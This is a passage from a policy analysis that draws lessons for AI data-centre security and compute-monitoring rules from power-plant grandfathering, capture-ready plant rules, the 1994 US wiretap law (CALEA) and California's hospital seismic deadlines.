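*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) gives political reasons for such exemptions, in addition to the usual ones of retrofit cost and fairness. Owners of existing plants have more influence than people who have not built one yet, and they gain when a rule makes it more expensive for competitors to enter the market. They may therefore support strict limits on new plants, as environmental groups often do for different reasons.

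Congress expected the exempt plants to close fairly soon, because people then thought a boiler would last about 30 years. Bialek and colleagues calculate that more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018, when the youngest were about 41 years old. In *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2016), Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke blame the exemption for grave and lasting damage to public health. The boilers' age alone does not prove Revesz and Lienke right, because some might have lasted that long under any rule.

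### Why an exemption can keep old plants running

Stavins explains the effect with a standard model of when owners replace machines. A simplified version, which ignores interest, shows how it works. Let M be the price of a new machine and N its yearly revenue after running costs, and suppose that maintenance costs m dollars more with each year of age. The owner retires the machine at age T, when maintenance takes up all the revenue:

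mT = N.

Competitors keep adding machines until the profit over a machine's life only just covers its price:

NT − mT²/2 = M.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

T = √(2M/m).

Suppose a rule adds 20% to the price of a new machine. T then rises by about 9.5% (a factor of √1.2), so a machine that would have lasted 30 years lasts almost 33. Owners of old machines benefit from the extra 20% without paying it. Nobody builds new plants until the price of electricity is high enough to cover their cost, and at that price it is worth repairing an old plant for longer.

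Scrubbers also cost money to run, which can change how much owners use each plant. Stavins cites a 1993 study by Stanton, which found that when demand was low, utilities cut the output of their new, scrubbed boilers and kept older ones at full power.

Total emissions depend on how many boilers there are, how long they run and how much they emit per hour. Keeping an old boiler increases the total only if it is dirtier than its replacement would have been. The strict limit also reduces emissions from the new boilers that owners do build, so longer plant lives do not necessarily mean more pollution. Researchers therefore have to measure the effects on plant life and pollution separately.

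### What the studies found

The earliest well-known estimate concerns cars, which had the same kind of rule. Howard Gruenspecht (1982) estimated how new-car prices affect sales and the scrapping of old cars, then applied the results to the stricter US exhaust limits of 1981. According to Stavins, Gruenspecht found that the limits would reduce new-car sales by 2–5% over five years. Because drivers kept older, dirtier cars, carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1% higher over the first four years than without the new limits, and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxides would fall from the start. By 1990, carbon monoxide would be 4.5% lower and hydrocarbons 15% lower than without the limits. Since the study dates from 1982, most of these figures must be projections.

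Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue (1993) used data from 1969 to 1983 to compare power plants in places with stricter and looser regulation. They estimated that regulation had increased the age of plants by more than 22%, but mostly found no significant effect of that extra age on emissions. Stavins suggests this was because the fuel efficiency of new coal plants had stopped improving in the 1970s, so an older plant may not have been much dirtier than a newer one.

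Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, used records of about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. In 1985, 87% of them were exempt from the federal emissions limit. In Heutel's model, owners decide each year whether to keep a boiler, replace it with one that burns coal or another fuel, add a scrubber, or buy cleaner coal. The model treats the federal limit as a charge on emissions per unit of fuel, which exempt boilers do not pay. Heutel estimated the size of the charge largely by comparing exempt and non-exempt boilers of similar age, then simulated other policies.

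Raising the charge on new boilers by 10%, while keeping the exemption for old ones, led owners to replace fewer old boilers. Emissions were still about 10% lower after ten years, because most of the boilers that owners decided not to install would have burned coal, which emits far more sulphur dioxide than gas or oil. Ending the exemption in 1985 led owners to replace about 350 more boilers in the first year, and by 1995 emissions were 60% lower than with the exemption.

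The 60% figure depends heavily on how the model represents the law. When Heutel applied the charge to total emissions instead of emissions per unit of fuel, ending the exemption cut pollution by only about 5%, because owners could save money by running old boilers less. Heutel considers the charge on emissions per unit of fuel more realistic, since the federal limits applied to the rate of emissions.

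The most recent estimate of the effect on plant life is also large. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2022 draft, accounted for state as well as federal limits. It found that the exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and added around 1,150 running hours a year. Those figures imply a yearly chance of retirement of about 4% without the exemption and 1.6% with it. At constant rates, half of a group of boilers would retire within 17 years without the exemption and within 43 years with it.

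Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimate the resulting harm from sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. The estimate in their 2022 draft was up to $65 billion, so the size of the harm is much less certain than the effect on plant retirements.

Some of the evidence on retirement is less clear. A preliminary draft of *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) found that plants in strictly regulated areas were more likely to retire than plants elsewhere, but that those plants were much less likely to retire if the surrounding areas were strict too. Bushnell and Wolfram take the second finding as a sign that the exemption kept old plants open, because an owner with no lightly regulated area nearby would find it expensive to replace a plant's output.

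Much of the apparent disagreement about emissions arises because some researchers compare a partial rule with a weaker rule, while others compare it with a rule that covers every plant.

| Study | Policies compared | Replacement of old units | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruenspecht, cars | Stricter limits on new cars, against the earlier limits | Slower | Two pollutants slightly higher at first, all three lower later |
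| Nelson and colleagues | Stricter regulation, against looser | Slower | Mostly no significant effect from the extra age |
| Heutel, first simulation | Stricter limits on new boilers, against the actual limits | Slower | Lower |
| Heutel, second simulation | Exemption, against no exemption | Slower | Much higher |
| Bialek-Gregory and colleagues | Exemption, against no exemption | Slower | Higher |

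The exemption slows replacement in all five comparisons. A rule for new units alone still seems to reduce pollution compared with a weaker rule, at least after a few years, but it achieves much less than a rule that also covers old units. The evidence that such rules leave the air dirtier than no rule at all is weaker, although one study that Stavins cites, by Maloney and Brady (1988), concludes that delayed retirement harmed the environment.

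Stavins expects the problem to be worst where equipment lasts a long time and new units are much cleaner than old ones. By analogy, an AI security rule that covered only new data centres would probably affect buildings more than chips. If it made new data centres more expensive, rents for exempt ones would rise, and their owners would have a reason to keep refilling them with new accelerators. The 9.5% longer life in the example above would add less than five months to the life of a chip that normally lasts four years.

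### Upgrades that owners avoid

An owner who could rebuild an old plant piece by piece would never need to build a new one. Congress tried to prevent this by ending the exemption for any plant that underwent a major modification, but major modifications were hard to distinguish from routine maintenance. The distinction became urgent in November 1999, when the US government sued seven utility companies and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, over work going back 15 to 20 years. The government wanted the plants to install scrubbers or close immediately, and it sought penalties of up to $27,500 a day for each violation.

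The modification rule could also block improvements. Bushnell and Wolfram describe how Detroit Edison proposed in 2000 to replace ageing turbine blades with newer, more reliable ones that would use less fuel. An EPA official decided that this was a major modification. To avoid the requirements for new plants, the company agreed not to increase the plant's output.

In *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, Bushnell and Wolfram (2012) measured whether stricter enforcement had discouraged such work more widely. In the earlier draft, they used plants that already had scrubbers as a comparison group, because those plants had little to lose from stricter enforcement. They found that enforcement reduced capital investment at the vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on emissions or on other inputs.

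In 2003 the EPA issued a rule that treated replacement work as routine, and so exempt, if it cost no more than 20% of the plant's capital cost in a year. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006, before it took effect. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, accept that the government's looser approach encouraged some useful modernisation. They argue that it also discouraged other modernisation that would otherwise have happened, because a more generous exemption makes an old plant more valuable to keep.

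A rule on AI data centres could create the same problem. Suppose it exempts existing halls from a security standard until their owners carry out a major refit. If changing the cooling pipes counted as a major refit, an owner might leave the hall as it was, or divide the work into several small projects, and so miss a chance to seal the floor cheaply. A fixed deadline for every hall would avoid this, since postponing a refit would no longer preserve the exemption. These are inferences from the power-plant cases, as no AI security standard yet ties compliance to a refit.

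### Reaching the exempt plants another way

Ending the exemption directly proved difficult. In October 1998 Senators Patrick Leahy and Joseph Lieberman each introduced a bill to bring old generating units under New Source Review, but Congress passed neither. Leahy's bill would have given the units ten years, according to *Billboards and Big Utilities*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*.

But Congress's 1990 amendments had already reached many of the same plants by capping total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and requiring owners to hold a tradable permit for each ton. The programme began with the largest boilers in 1995 and later covered nearly all sizeable ones, whatever their age. An owner could install a scrubber, buy cleaner coal, run the plant less or buy permits from someone who could cut emissions more cheaply. Stavins recommends this approach because owners of old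 and new plants then face the same cost for each extra ton they emit.

The original exemption therefore delayed regulation of old plants for many years but did not foreclose it. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues find that the exemption still affected retirements long after Congress and the states added newer rules.

For AI compute, the nearest equivalent is a rule that depends on what a data centre does rather than on its age. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access partly works this way, since it can apply to chips already abroad. The approach is harder to use against spies. A power plant's owner can buy a permit from a cleaner plant elsewhere, but extra security in one data centre does not protect a model in another.

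### Weak policy while capacity is growing

The US exemption mostly concerned existing plants, but a weak early policy also affects what people build next. Christoph Bertram and colleagues studied this effect in *Carbon lock-in through capital stock inertia associated with weak near-term climate policies* (2015). They used nine models of the world's energy system and economy to compare policies up to 2030, each followed by an effort to meet the same strict long-term climate target.

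The target works like a budget, because warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people emit over time. Weak policy until 2030 uses up more of the budget and encourages investors to build coal plants designed to run for decades. Governments then have to cut emissions faster, and owners have to close many of the plants early, which raises the later cost.

A one-gigawatt coal plant emits roughly 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 200 million tonnes over a 40-year life. If the government adopts a strict policy when the plant is ten years old, it can either let the plant emit another 150 million tonnes, which others must offset with deeper cuts, or close it with three quarters of its life unused. A rule introduced before construction would have avoided that choice.

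These model results assume that investors build as if weak policy would last. Investors who expected a stricter rule would build fewer coal plants. How long plants stay open also depends on demand. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) cites a report that utilities facing sudden growth in demand from data centres often run existing coal and gas plants harder and postpone retirements.

This argument applies to AI where it concerns the growth of long-lived capacity under weak rules. If developers build most of their large campuses before a standard for walls and shielding exists, a later government will face more owners with more to lose. The carbon budget has no close equivalent in AI, because carbon dioxide from a closed plant stays in the air, whereas an unprotected data centre stops being a target once it closes or its owner secures it.

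### Capture-ready plants

European governments tried to ensure that new fossil-fuel plants could add carbon capture later. Carbon capture removes carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust so that the operator can compress it and pump it underground. The equipment takes up a lot of land, so an operator who builds on every part of a site may have nowhere to put it later.

Article 33 of EU Directive 2009/31/EC applied to new combustion plants of 300 megawatts or more. Operators had to assess whether suitable carbon dioxide storage sites were available, and whether transporting the gas and retrofitting capture equipment were technically and economically feasible. If all three conditions were met, the authorities had to ensure that the operator set aside enough space for the capture equipment. The directive did not require anyone to install it.

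The United Kingdom applied the same size threshold. Its 2009 guidance required applicants to show that they had enough space, a workable retrofit design, a possible offshore storage area and a route to it. They also had to show that carbon capture could plausibly become economic during the plant's life, and keep their plans under review.

No operator appears to have added full-scale capture to a plant built under these rules. One attempt came fairly close, at a new coal plant in Rotterdam designed with later capture in mind. The companies behind the project withdrew in 2017, even though the EU and the Dutch government had offered grants.

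Operators in Canada and Texas added large carbon capture systems to coal boilers that dated from about 1970 and 1982, long before anyone wrote a capture-ready rule. Both projects had government grants and supplied the carbon dioxide to oil fields. These cases suggest that money matters more than space on the site, although space is useful.

The break-even test described earlier helps explain the result. Reserving land reduced the cost of a retrofit from R to r, but r was still very high because the operator had to buy the capture equipment, give up part of the plant's output to run it, and pay for pipelines and storage. Governments were therefore reluctant to require capture, so p stayed low. Readiness kept later capture possible at little cost, but it did not make capture more likely. It also let governments approve new plants without deciding who would pay for capture or when.

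Readiness provisions for AI data centres could fail in the same way. Reserving a duct or floor space is more likely to be useful if the law also states who pays for the later work and what will trigger the full requirement, such as a date or a published security standard. Readiness also works better when the remaining work is cheap, and adding a recording device to a spare slot is much cheaper than sealing and shielding a whole hall. This too is an inference, but the capture-ready rules are a close parallel because they also reserved space for equipment that no law yet required.

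### A weak rule can backfire without any old equipment

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes another way partial regulation can reduce safety. It models two companies, one that develops a general-purpose AI model and one that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Both can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product in the simplest version of the model.

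Let g be the safety level that the developer reaches and s the level after the specialist has finished. With an equal split of revenue and the simplest costs, the profits are

developer: s/2 − g²

specialist: s/2 − (s − g)².

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each earns 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver a level of at least 0.38, which the specialist already exceeds. The developer can then spend nothing on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.38 anyway. The developer's profit rises slightly to 0.19, the specialist's falls to about 0.046, and the safety level drops from 0.5 to 0.38.

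Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The proof assumes particular forms for costs and revenue, and the paper does not test the effect on real companies. They also show that rules on both companies can help everyone. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it would without regulation. Without regulation, each would have liked the other to invest more, but neither could rely on the other's promise to do so.

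This result is not evidence of hardware lock-in, because the model contains no ageing equipment, retrofit costs or exemptions for old units. The harm comes from one company leaving the work to another, which could happen even in an industry that constantly replaced all its equipment. If the regulator corrected the rule, the companies in the model would change their behaviour at once, whereas owners of old power plants would still have their old equipment.

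The remedies also differ. In this model, a rule on the specialist cannot backfire if it requires at least the safety level the companies would have reached without it, so making the rule strict enough solves the problem. For power plants, stricter limits on new units made owners keep the exempt ones longer. A government that confused the two problems might tighten its standard for new data centres and so make old ones more valuable.

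## Telephone wiretap law: adding a monitoring function to networks already in service

The Clean Air Act limited what old power plants could emit. A rule on AI clusters might instead require old equipment to do something new, such as record its activity for inspectors. The closest precedent is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which required US telephone carriers to build in a means for police to intercept calls with a court's permission. Thousands of telephone switches without that function were already in service, and Congress offered money to modify them.

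### What digital switches had made difficult

Police once tapped a telephone by attaching wires to the terminal posts of the suspect's line. By the mid-1990s carriers were using digital switches, which are specialised computers that connect calls, and police needed the carrier's help. For example, a switch could forward a suspect's calls to another number before they reached the tapped line, and mobile phones had no fixed line to tap.

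*The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, lists 183 cases in which telephone technology hindered wiretaps, which the FBI presented to Congress in April 1994. In 54 of them, mobile networks could not support enough taps at once. In another 33, investigators could not capture the digits a suspect dialled. Speed dialling, voice mail and call forwarding accounted for 42 more.

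That is a small number for the whole country, but it probably understates the problem. State and local officials later told the auditors that they did not seek a court order when they knew a carrier could not comply.

### The Act and its cut-off date

Under the Act, as it appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 47* (2011), a carrier that receives a court order must be able to:

1. isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them without including anyone else's;
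2. identify where each call comes from and where it goes;
3. deliver this information to a place away from the carrier's premises;
4. do all this without alerting the subscriber or exposing other people's communications.

Congress left the engineering to the industry. The government cannot demand a particular design, and a carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. Manufacturers must supply the necessary features at a reasonable charge. Carriers do not have to decrypt messages that customers have encrypted themselves.

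The Act became law on 25 October 1994 and gave carriers four years to comply. It separated their older equipment from newer equipment using a cutoff date much earlier than that deadline, and allowed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, to excuse some of the newer equipment.

| Equipment | Who pays for the change | What happens without government money |
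|---|---|---|
| Deployed by 1 January 1995 | The government may pay all reasonable costs | If the carrier has asked for payment, the equipment counts as compliant until the carrier replaces it, significantly upgrades it or makes another major modification |
| Deployed later | The carrier | The carrier must comply anyway, unless the FCC finds that compliance is not reasonably achievable |

The cut-off came only 68 days after enactment, so carriers had little time to install exempt equipment. But a carrier that bought a switch in 1996 became responsible for a function that nobody had fully specified, because the industry did not publish its standard until December 1997. An early cut-off date for AI hardware would likewise prevent a rush to buy exempt equipment, but buyers might not know what they would have to add.

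The phrase "major modification" also appears in the power-plant rules, where it discouraged some owners from upgrading. It probably did less harm to telephone networks, because a carrier that lost its exemption mostly had to activate software, which costs far less than installing a scrubber.

### Nearly eight years of extensions

By March 1998, seven months before the deadline, no carrier had modified any equipment under the Act and the FBI had paid nothing, according to an earlier audit by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The FBI and the industry were still arguing about what the law required.

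The FBI wanted nine functions that the industry's standard left out, such as identifying everyone active on a conference call. The FCC ordered carriers to provide six of them in August 1999. A year later an appeals court told the FCC to reconsider four, and in April 2002 the FCC reaffirmed all six. The carrier Qwest claimed that the original standard already provided about 95% of what the Act required. If so, a dispute over the remaining 5% delayed much of the other 95%. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General considers the slow development of standards the main reason work on landlines was still unfinished in 2006.

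The FCC moved the deadline for newer equipment from October 1998 to June 2000 because carriers could not yet buy technology that met even the industry's standard. It then granted extensions to June 2002 and June 2004, and in 2004 carriers began asking for two more years. The FBI supported most of these requests if carriers gave it a schedule and dealt with high-priority areas first, because the extra time let them install the software during normal upgrades. About 1,400 carriers with 10,784 switches took part in the first round, and about 400 carriers with 1,287 switches in the last.

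The extensions also made the Act hard to enforce. A court could fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day for defying an enforcement order, but by 2006 the FBI had never sought one. The bureau explained that older equipment counted as compliant until the government agreed to pay and that extensions covered the newer equipment.

One carrier told the auditors that developing the software usually took 18 to 24 months. Deciding what the software should do took much longer. A government that wants to monitor AI clusters could avoid some of this delay by first requiring the functions everyone accepts and adding the disputed ones later, as one carrier suggested for telephones.

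### What the money bought

Congress authorised $500 million for the work for 1995 to 1998. The sum was a compromise between widely differing estimates from police and the industry, few of which relied on formal engineering analysis. About four fifths of the money reached the fund in the 2000 and 2001 financial years, after the original deadline.

The FBI spent most of it on nationwide software licences from manufacturers that supplied more than 90% of US telephone lines. Carriers could then install the software free of charge on old or new switches. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008) gives the final account:

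| Use of the fund | Amount |
|---|---|
| Software licences | $451.7 million |
| Installing, activating and testing the software | $7.5 million |
| Taken back by Congress in 2007 | $40.3 million |

The auditors could not judge whether the licences were worth the price, because manufacturers would not disclose their costs. Outside the fund, the FBI had spent about $93 million on administration by 2006 and more than $40 million on its own tools for tapping switches that had no built-in wiretap function.

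Even with a software licence, the carrier still had to activate the software, train staff, set security procedures and sometimes add hardware before a switch was ready. The FBI agreed to pay two large carriers a total of $4.5 million to do this on 1,825 older switches, or about $2,500 per switch. Other carriers reported much higher costs. One said it had spent nearly $24,000 per switch on 747 switches, and another more than $33,000 per switch on 222. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not audit those claims and warns against comparing them because the networks differed so much. Another carrier opened negotiations by asking for $170 million, which the FBI rejected as completely unjustified.

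These figures are a reason to be cautious about early estimates for AI monitoring, because even after carriers had done the work, nobody could establish what a reasonable price per switch would have been.

### How many old switches changed

More than ten years after the Act, newer equipment mostly complied, but older equipment often did not. The FBI's estimates differ from the figures that eight carriers gave the auditors, but both show this pattern where they separate old equipment from new.

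| Equipment | FBI estimate of share ready | Ready at the carriers interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Older landline switches | 10–20% of landline switches of all ages | 1,624 of 4,135 (39%) |
| Newer landline switches | Included above | 1,285 of 1,285 |
| Older mobile switches | About 50% | None still in service |
| Newer mobile switches | About 90% | 872 of 872 |

Neither the FBI nor the FCC knew the true figures, because carriers had no duty to report them. The regulators also did not have a complete list of carriers. Among the landline companies interviewed, one had converted all 634 of its older switches, and another had converted none of its 1,900. The companies that had not finished said they were waiting for the FBI's money.

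Most of the switches that could not produce a compliant wiretap already had the software installed. In December 2005 the FBI surveyed carriers about 3,858 switches, and 1,530 of them could not produce a compliant tap. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that 169 of these lacked the software and that on 151 it was installed but not activated. On the other 1,210, the software was active, but the carrier had not trained its staff or otherwise made the function available to police.

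There seems to be no count of how many old switches carriers replaced without first modifying them, but the interviews give some indication. The three mobile carriers no longer had any equipment from before the cut-off, while about three quarters of the landline companies' switches were that old. Mobile networks were also younger and growing quickly, so replacement explains only part of the difference.

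The old landline switches had become less important to police. Portable devices accounted for 88% of court-authorised wiretaps in 2004, and the auditors advised the FBI to reconsider spending its last $45 million on landlines. After Congress took back most of that money in 2007, the FBI gave up its plans to pay more landline carriers. Carriers that had not been paid could leave their old switches unchanged until they replaced or substantially upgraded them.

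Where the function worked, police could often start receiving data within a day, compared with up to several weeks before, and technicians no longer had to travel to the switch. But carriers charged about $2,200 for a tap with the new features, against about $250 for a traditional one. Of 82 agencies that carried out surveillance, 31 told the auditors that fees limited how much they used it.

The Act also did not settle how carriers should deliver the data. One Californian agency would have had to install a dedicated line to each of about 225 switches, for a total of about $292,500, so it kept using traditional taps. A law on AI monitoring could fail in the same way if it required operators to provide data but gave inspectors no affordable way to receive and analyse it.

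### When calls moved to the internet

The Act exempts "information services", which store, process or retrieve information and include electronic messaging. According to the FBI, people in 1994 used the internet to look things up, not as a telephone service. Companies later began selling internet telephony, which sends speech over the internet as packets of data. A market research firm counted 3 million residential customers in the United States in 2005 and forecast 27 million by the end of 2009. Someone who switched to one of these companies could move from a service the Act covered to one that was arguably exempt.

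Congress had allowed the FCC to treat a company as a telephone carrier if its service replaced "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and doing so was in the public interest. In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to bring broadband and internet telephony under the Act.

The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) adopted a test based on function. The Act could cover a service that replaced a significant part of what one subscriber had used a telephone line for, even if few people had switched to it. Internet calls met this test, and so did broadband, because in 1994 people commonly dialled in to the internet over a telephone line. Opponents argued that the word "switching" in the Act referred only to the telephone equipment of 1994. The FCC replied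 that this part of the Act was meant to cover newer technology, and that their reading would leave it almost unable to do so.

The order applied to broadband companies with their own facilities, and to internet telephone services that could exchange calls with the ordinary telephone network. It did not cover direct calls between computers that had no way to reach that network. The companies covered had until May 2007 to comply, more than 12 years after the Act became law. An appeals court upheld the FCC's decision in June 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2009). Carriers had to pay for the changes themselves.

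The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told the auditors that the extension would raise prices, slow innovation and push development to countries where companies did not have to comply. An AI monitoring law would probably face similar objections.

If such a law covered only GPUs, developers could switch to other accelerators, and if it covered only large training runs, they could do more of their work through inference. Lawmakers could avoid having to legislate again by letting a regulator extend the law to whatever replaced the covered activity, though companies would then be less certain what the law might later require.

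### Can intruders use the same access?

Many security experts object that anyone who gains control of a function for secretly copying calls can use it. In an early example from 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used interception software in Vodafone's Greek network to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. The software had come with an upgrade to the switches, but Vodafone had not yet bought the system its staff needed to manage it. A function installed for later use can therefore be a security risk before its owner starts using it, partly because the owner has little reason to monitor it.

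The United States discovered a much larger intrusion in 2024. Jacobs's *FCC rolls back plan to make cybersecurity a legal duty for telecom carriers* reports that a campaign called Salt Typhoon, which investigators link to China, breached more than 200 US phone and internet companies over several years. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* names Verizon, AT&T and Lumen among them. It also reports that Anne Neuberger, then a White House security official, said the hackers recorded calls of "very senior" political figures.

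Officials have confirmed less about the interception systems themselves. In a joint statement on 13 November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) attributed the intrusions to hackers affiliated with China. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They said the hackers had also copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" under court orders.

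That information could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI was watching. But the FBI and CISA did not say that the hackers had entered an interception system or used one to listen to calls. The breach therefore supports the objection but does not show how much damage the built-in access caused.

Defenders of interception mandates reply that spies target telephone networks with or without such mandates. Jacobs describes hackers who got in through flaws in routers and other devices at the edges of networks. Carriers keep call records for their own purposes, so much of the stolen data would have existed anyway. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that the government had received a warning four years earlier about a "perilous" situation in the country's networks.

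If the Act were repealed, police would still wiretap, but they would return to improvised taps, which might be less secure than a well-designed system. As a safeguard, the Act also requires a carrier's employee to intervene personally before an interception at the carrier's switches can begin.

This reply is convincing for call records but less so for wiretaps. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the Act made taps quicker partly because carriers could set them up remotely, from one place, for their whole network. An intruder who gained access to that place could do the same. Some record of court orders would exist under any system, but a single thief could probably obtain more of the orders if the record were central and networked.

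In January 2025 the FCC tried to strengthen the safeguards by ruling that the Act obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It later revoked the ruling by two votes to one. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, argued that the ruling went beyond what Congress intended. The majority preferred narrower rules and voluntary measures by carriers, which were to include separating interception systems more strictly from the rest of the network. Regulators had required carriers to provide interception access for decades, but they could not agree on a general duty to protect the surrounding network.

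The agencies that receive the information need protection too. Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues report in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (2026) that the FBI found suspicious activity on its own networks. An unnamed source told them the activity involved a system for managing wiretaps and foreign intelligence warrants. They could not establish whether it was connected to Salt Typhoon.

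### How far the comparison applies to AI

A few companies design most of the world's accelerators, much as a few manufacturers supplied most American telephone switches. A government could therefore reach a large share of the accelerators already in use by paying for, or requiring, a few software updates. The telephone case suggests that the government should also fund activation and training, and require operators to report whether the monitoring function works.

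Many landline switches from before 1995 were still in service in 2006. AI chips become outdated faster, and most old ones would drop out of frontier use during a delay of nearly eight years. But in that time developers would install about two generations of new chips without the monitoring function.

The comparison is weakest where the inspector distrusts the operator. Under the 1994 Act, the carrier helps police wiretap a customer they suspect, but an AI inspector may suspect the company or government that owns the cluster, controls the building and employs the technicians. A safeguard that depends on the operator's employee switching on the tap would then be useless, and the equipment would have to resist tampering by its owner. The Act is little help here because it exempts equipment that supports private networks, which would probably include the network inside an AI cluster.

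Police can also understand most telephone calls by listening to them, whereas inspectors cannot yet reliably work out everything a cluster is doing from its network traffic. Inspectors would probably need to monitor a whole cluster for as long as it operated, rather than one subscriber for a month or two under a court order, and would therefore have far more data to analyse and protect.

The security risk would depend on the tap's design. A network tap that gives inspectors only hashes would expose much less to a thief than a telephone wiretap system does, but one that can read traffic between chips might expose the model itself. Designers can limit this risk by collecting only what the rule requires, but they have to know the requirement before they build the tap.

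## California hospitals: what happened when old buildings were given a deadline

Telephone carriers could leave old switches unchanged if the FBI did not pay for the work, but in 1994 California ordered its hospitals to strengthen, replace or stop using their weakest buildings by fixed dates, largely at their own expense. The results are relevant to the walls, floors and pipes of data centres because hospital buildings also last for decades, and their owners can hardly close them for a year of construction.

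### Two earthquakes and two laws

The 1971 San Fernando earthquake killed 64 people and severely damaged two hospitals. Three buildings at one of them partly collapsed, although they dated from 1970 and had been designed to resist earthquakes, according to the RAND study *Updating the Costs of Compliance for California’s Hospital Seismic Safety Standards* (Preston, LaTourrette and colleagues, 2019).

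The state legislature responded with the Alquist Act, which set stricter standards for hospitals built from March 1973. It exempted existing buildings because lawmakers expected owners to retire them eventually, just as Congress expected old power plants to be retired. *How California earthquake rules affect hospitals*, a guide by the consultancy Wipfli, cites a 1990 study in which more than 83% of the state's hospital beds were in buildings that still did not meet the 1973 standard.

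The Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles in January 1994 and damaged 11 hospitals. Preston and colleagues report that buildings from after the 1973 Act generally stayed structurally sound, while many of the damaged buildings had problems partly because of their age. But newer hospitals also suffered damage to equipment and services. A hospital without water or electricity may have to close even if its frame is intact. Eight of the 91 acute-care hospitals in Los Angeles County evacuated some or all of their patients. No death was directly attributable to a hospital failure, and other hospitals had enough room for the patients.

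Senate Bill 1953 (SB 1953), passed later that year, extended the Act to existing buildings. Hospitals had until January 2001 to submit an evaluation of every building, and the state used these evaluations to rate each building's structure and the bracing of its equipment. The other requirements came in stages.

| What the hospital had to do | Original deadline |
|---|---|
| Brace alarms, emergency lighting, backup power, communications and medical gas | 2002 |
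| Stop using buildings at significant risk of collapse for acute care | 2008 |
| Brace equipment in critical care areas, laboratories and pharmacies | 2008 |
| Make every acute-care building able to keep working after a major earthquake, with water and waste storage for 72 hours | 2030 |

Acute care means round-the-clock inpatient treatment. An owner could also comply by moving that treatment out of a weak building and using the building for something else. The last deadline was 36 years away because most of the old buildings would be at least 50 years old by then, and lawmakers assumed owners would want to replace them anyway.

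### Seventeen extra years

California extended the deadline for buildings at risk of collapse from 2008 to 2025 in several steps. The main steps below come from Preston and colleagues and from *Changes to Seismic Safety Law*, a list kept by HCAI, the state department that regulates hospital construction.

| Year of the change | Who could get more time | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Hospitals that agreed to move services into a compliant building | 2013 |
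| 2006 | Hospitals with construction under way but delayed for reasons beyond their control | 2015 |
| 2007 | City and county hospitals, and others in financial hardship | 2020 |
| 2011 | Most other hospitals, if they met interim targets | 2020 |
| 2018 | Hospitals still retrofitting or replacing a building | July 2022 |
| 2018 | Hospitals with a plan to rebuild | January 2025 |

The legislature also passed bills giving individual hospitals more time, including one in the small city of Willits in 2015 and one in the Los Angeles neighbourhood of Tarzana in 2017.

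In 2024 lawmakers tried again to extend the collapse deadline, but Governor Gavin Newsom refused more time for ten buildings at four hospitals (*SB 1119 Veto Message*, 2024). He also vetoed Senate Bill 1432, which would have let any hospital apply to postpone the 2030 deadline to 2035. He did sign a narrower law, Assembly Bill 869, which allows eligible small, rural and some other hospitals up to three years beyond 2030 (HCAI, *Seismic Compliance Plan, and AB 869 Delays Beyond 2030 Deadline*, 2025). The California Hospital Association says a further two years are possible, depending on financial need or construction delays.

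### How many buildings complied

In 2001 the state rated 1,027 buildings, about 40% of all acute-care buildings, as being at significant risk of collapse. By 2009, a year after the original deadline, only about a fifth had left that category, leaving 825.

By 2010 just 145 buildings still needed work before the 2013 deadline. Most of this drop came from reclassifying buildings rather than strengthening them. From late 2007 the state let hospitals reassess their buildings with Hazus, a computer model that estimates earthquake damage. This halved the number in the worst category, and in 2010 the state relaxed the threshold further. Many of the reclassified buildings may well have been unlikely to collapse, as the model estimated, but reclassification moved much of the work to the 2030 deadline.

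In September 2018 Preston and colleagues counted 184 collapse-risk buildings at 76 hospitals, about 6% of the total. The 2010 figure was lower, at 145, probably because it left out buildings that already had extensions. Another 631 buildings were unlikely to collapse but needed structural work by 2030. Only 23 of the state's 418 acute-care hospitals met every 2030 requirement, including those for equipment.

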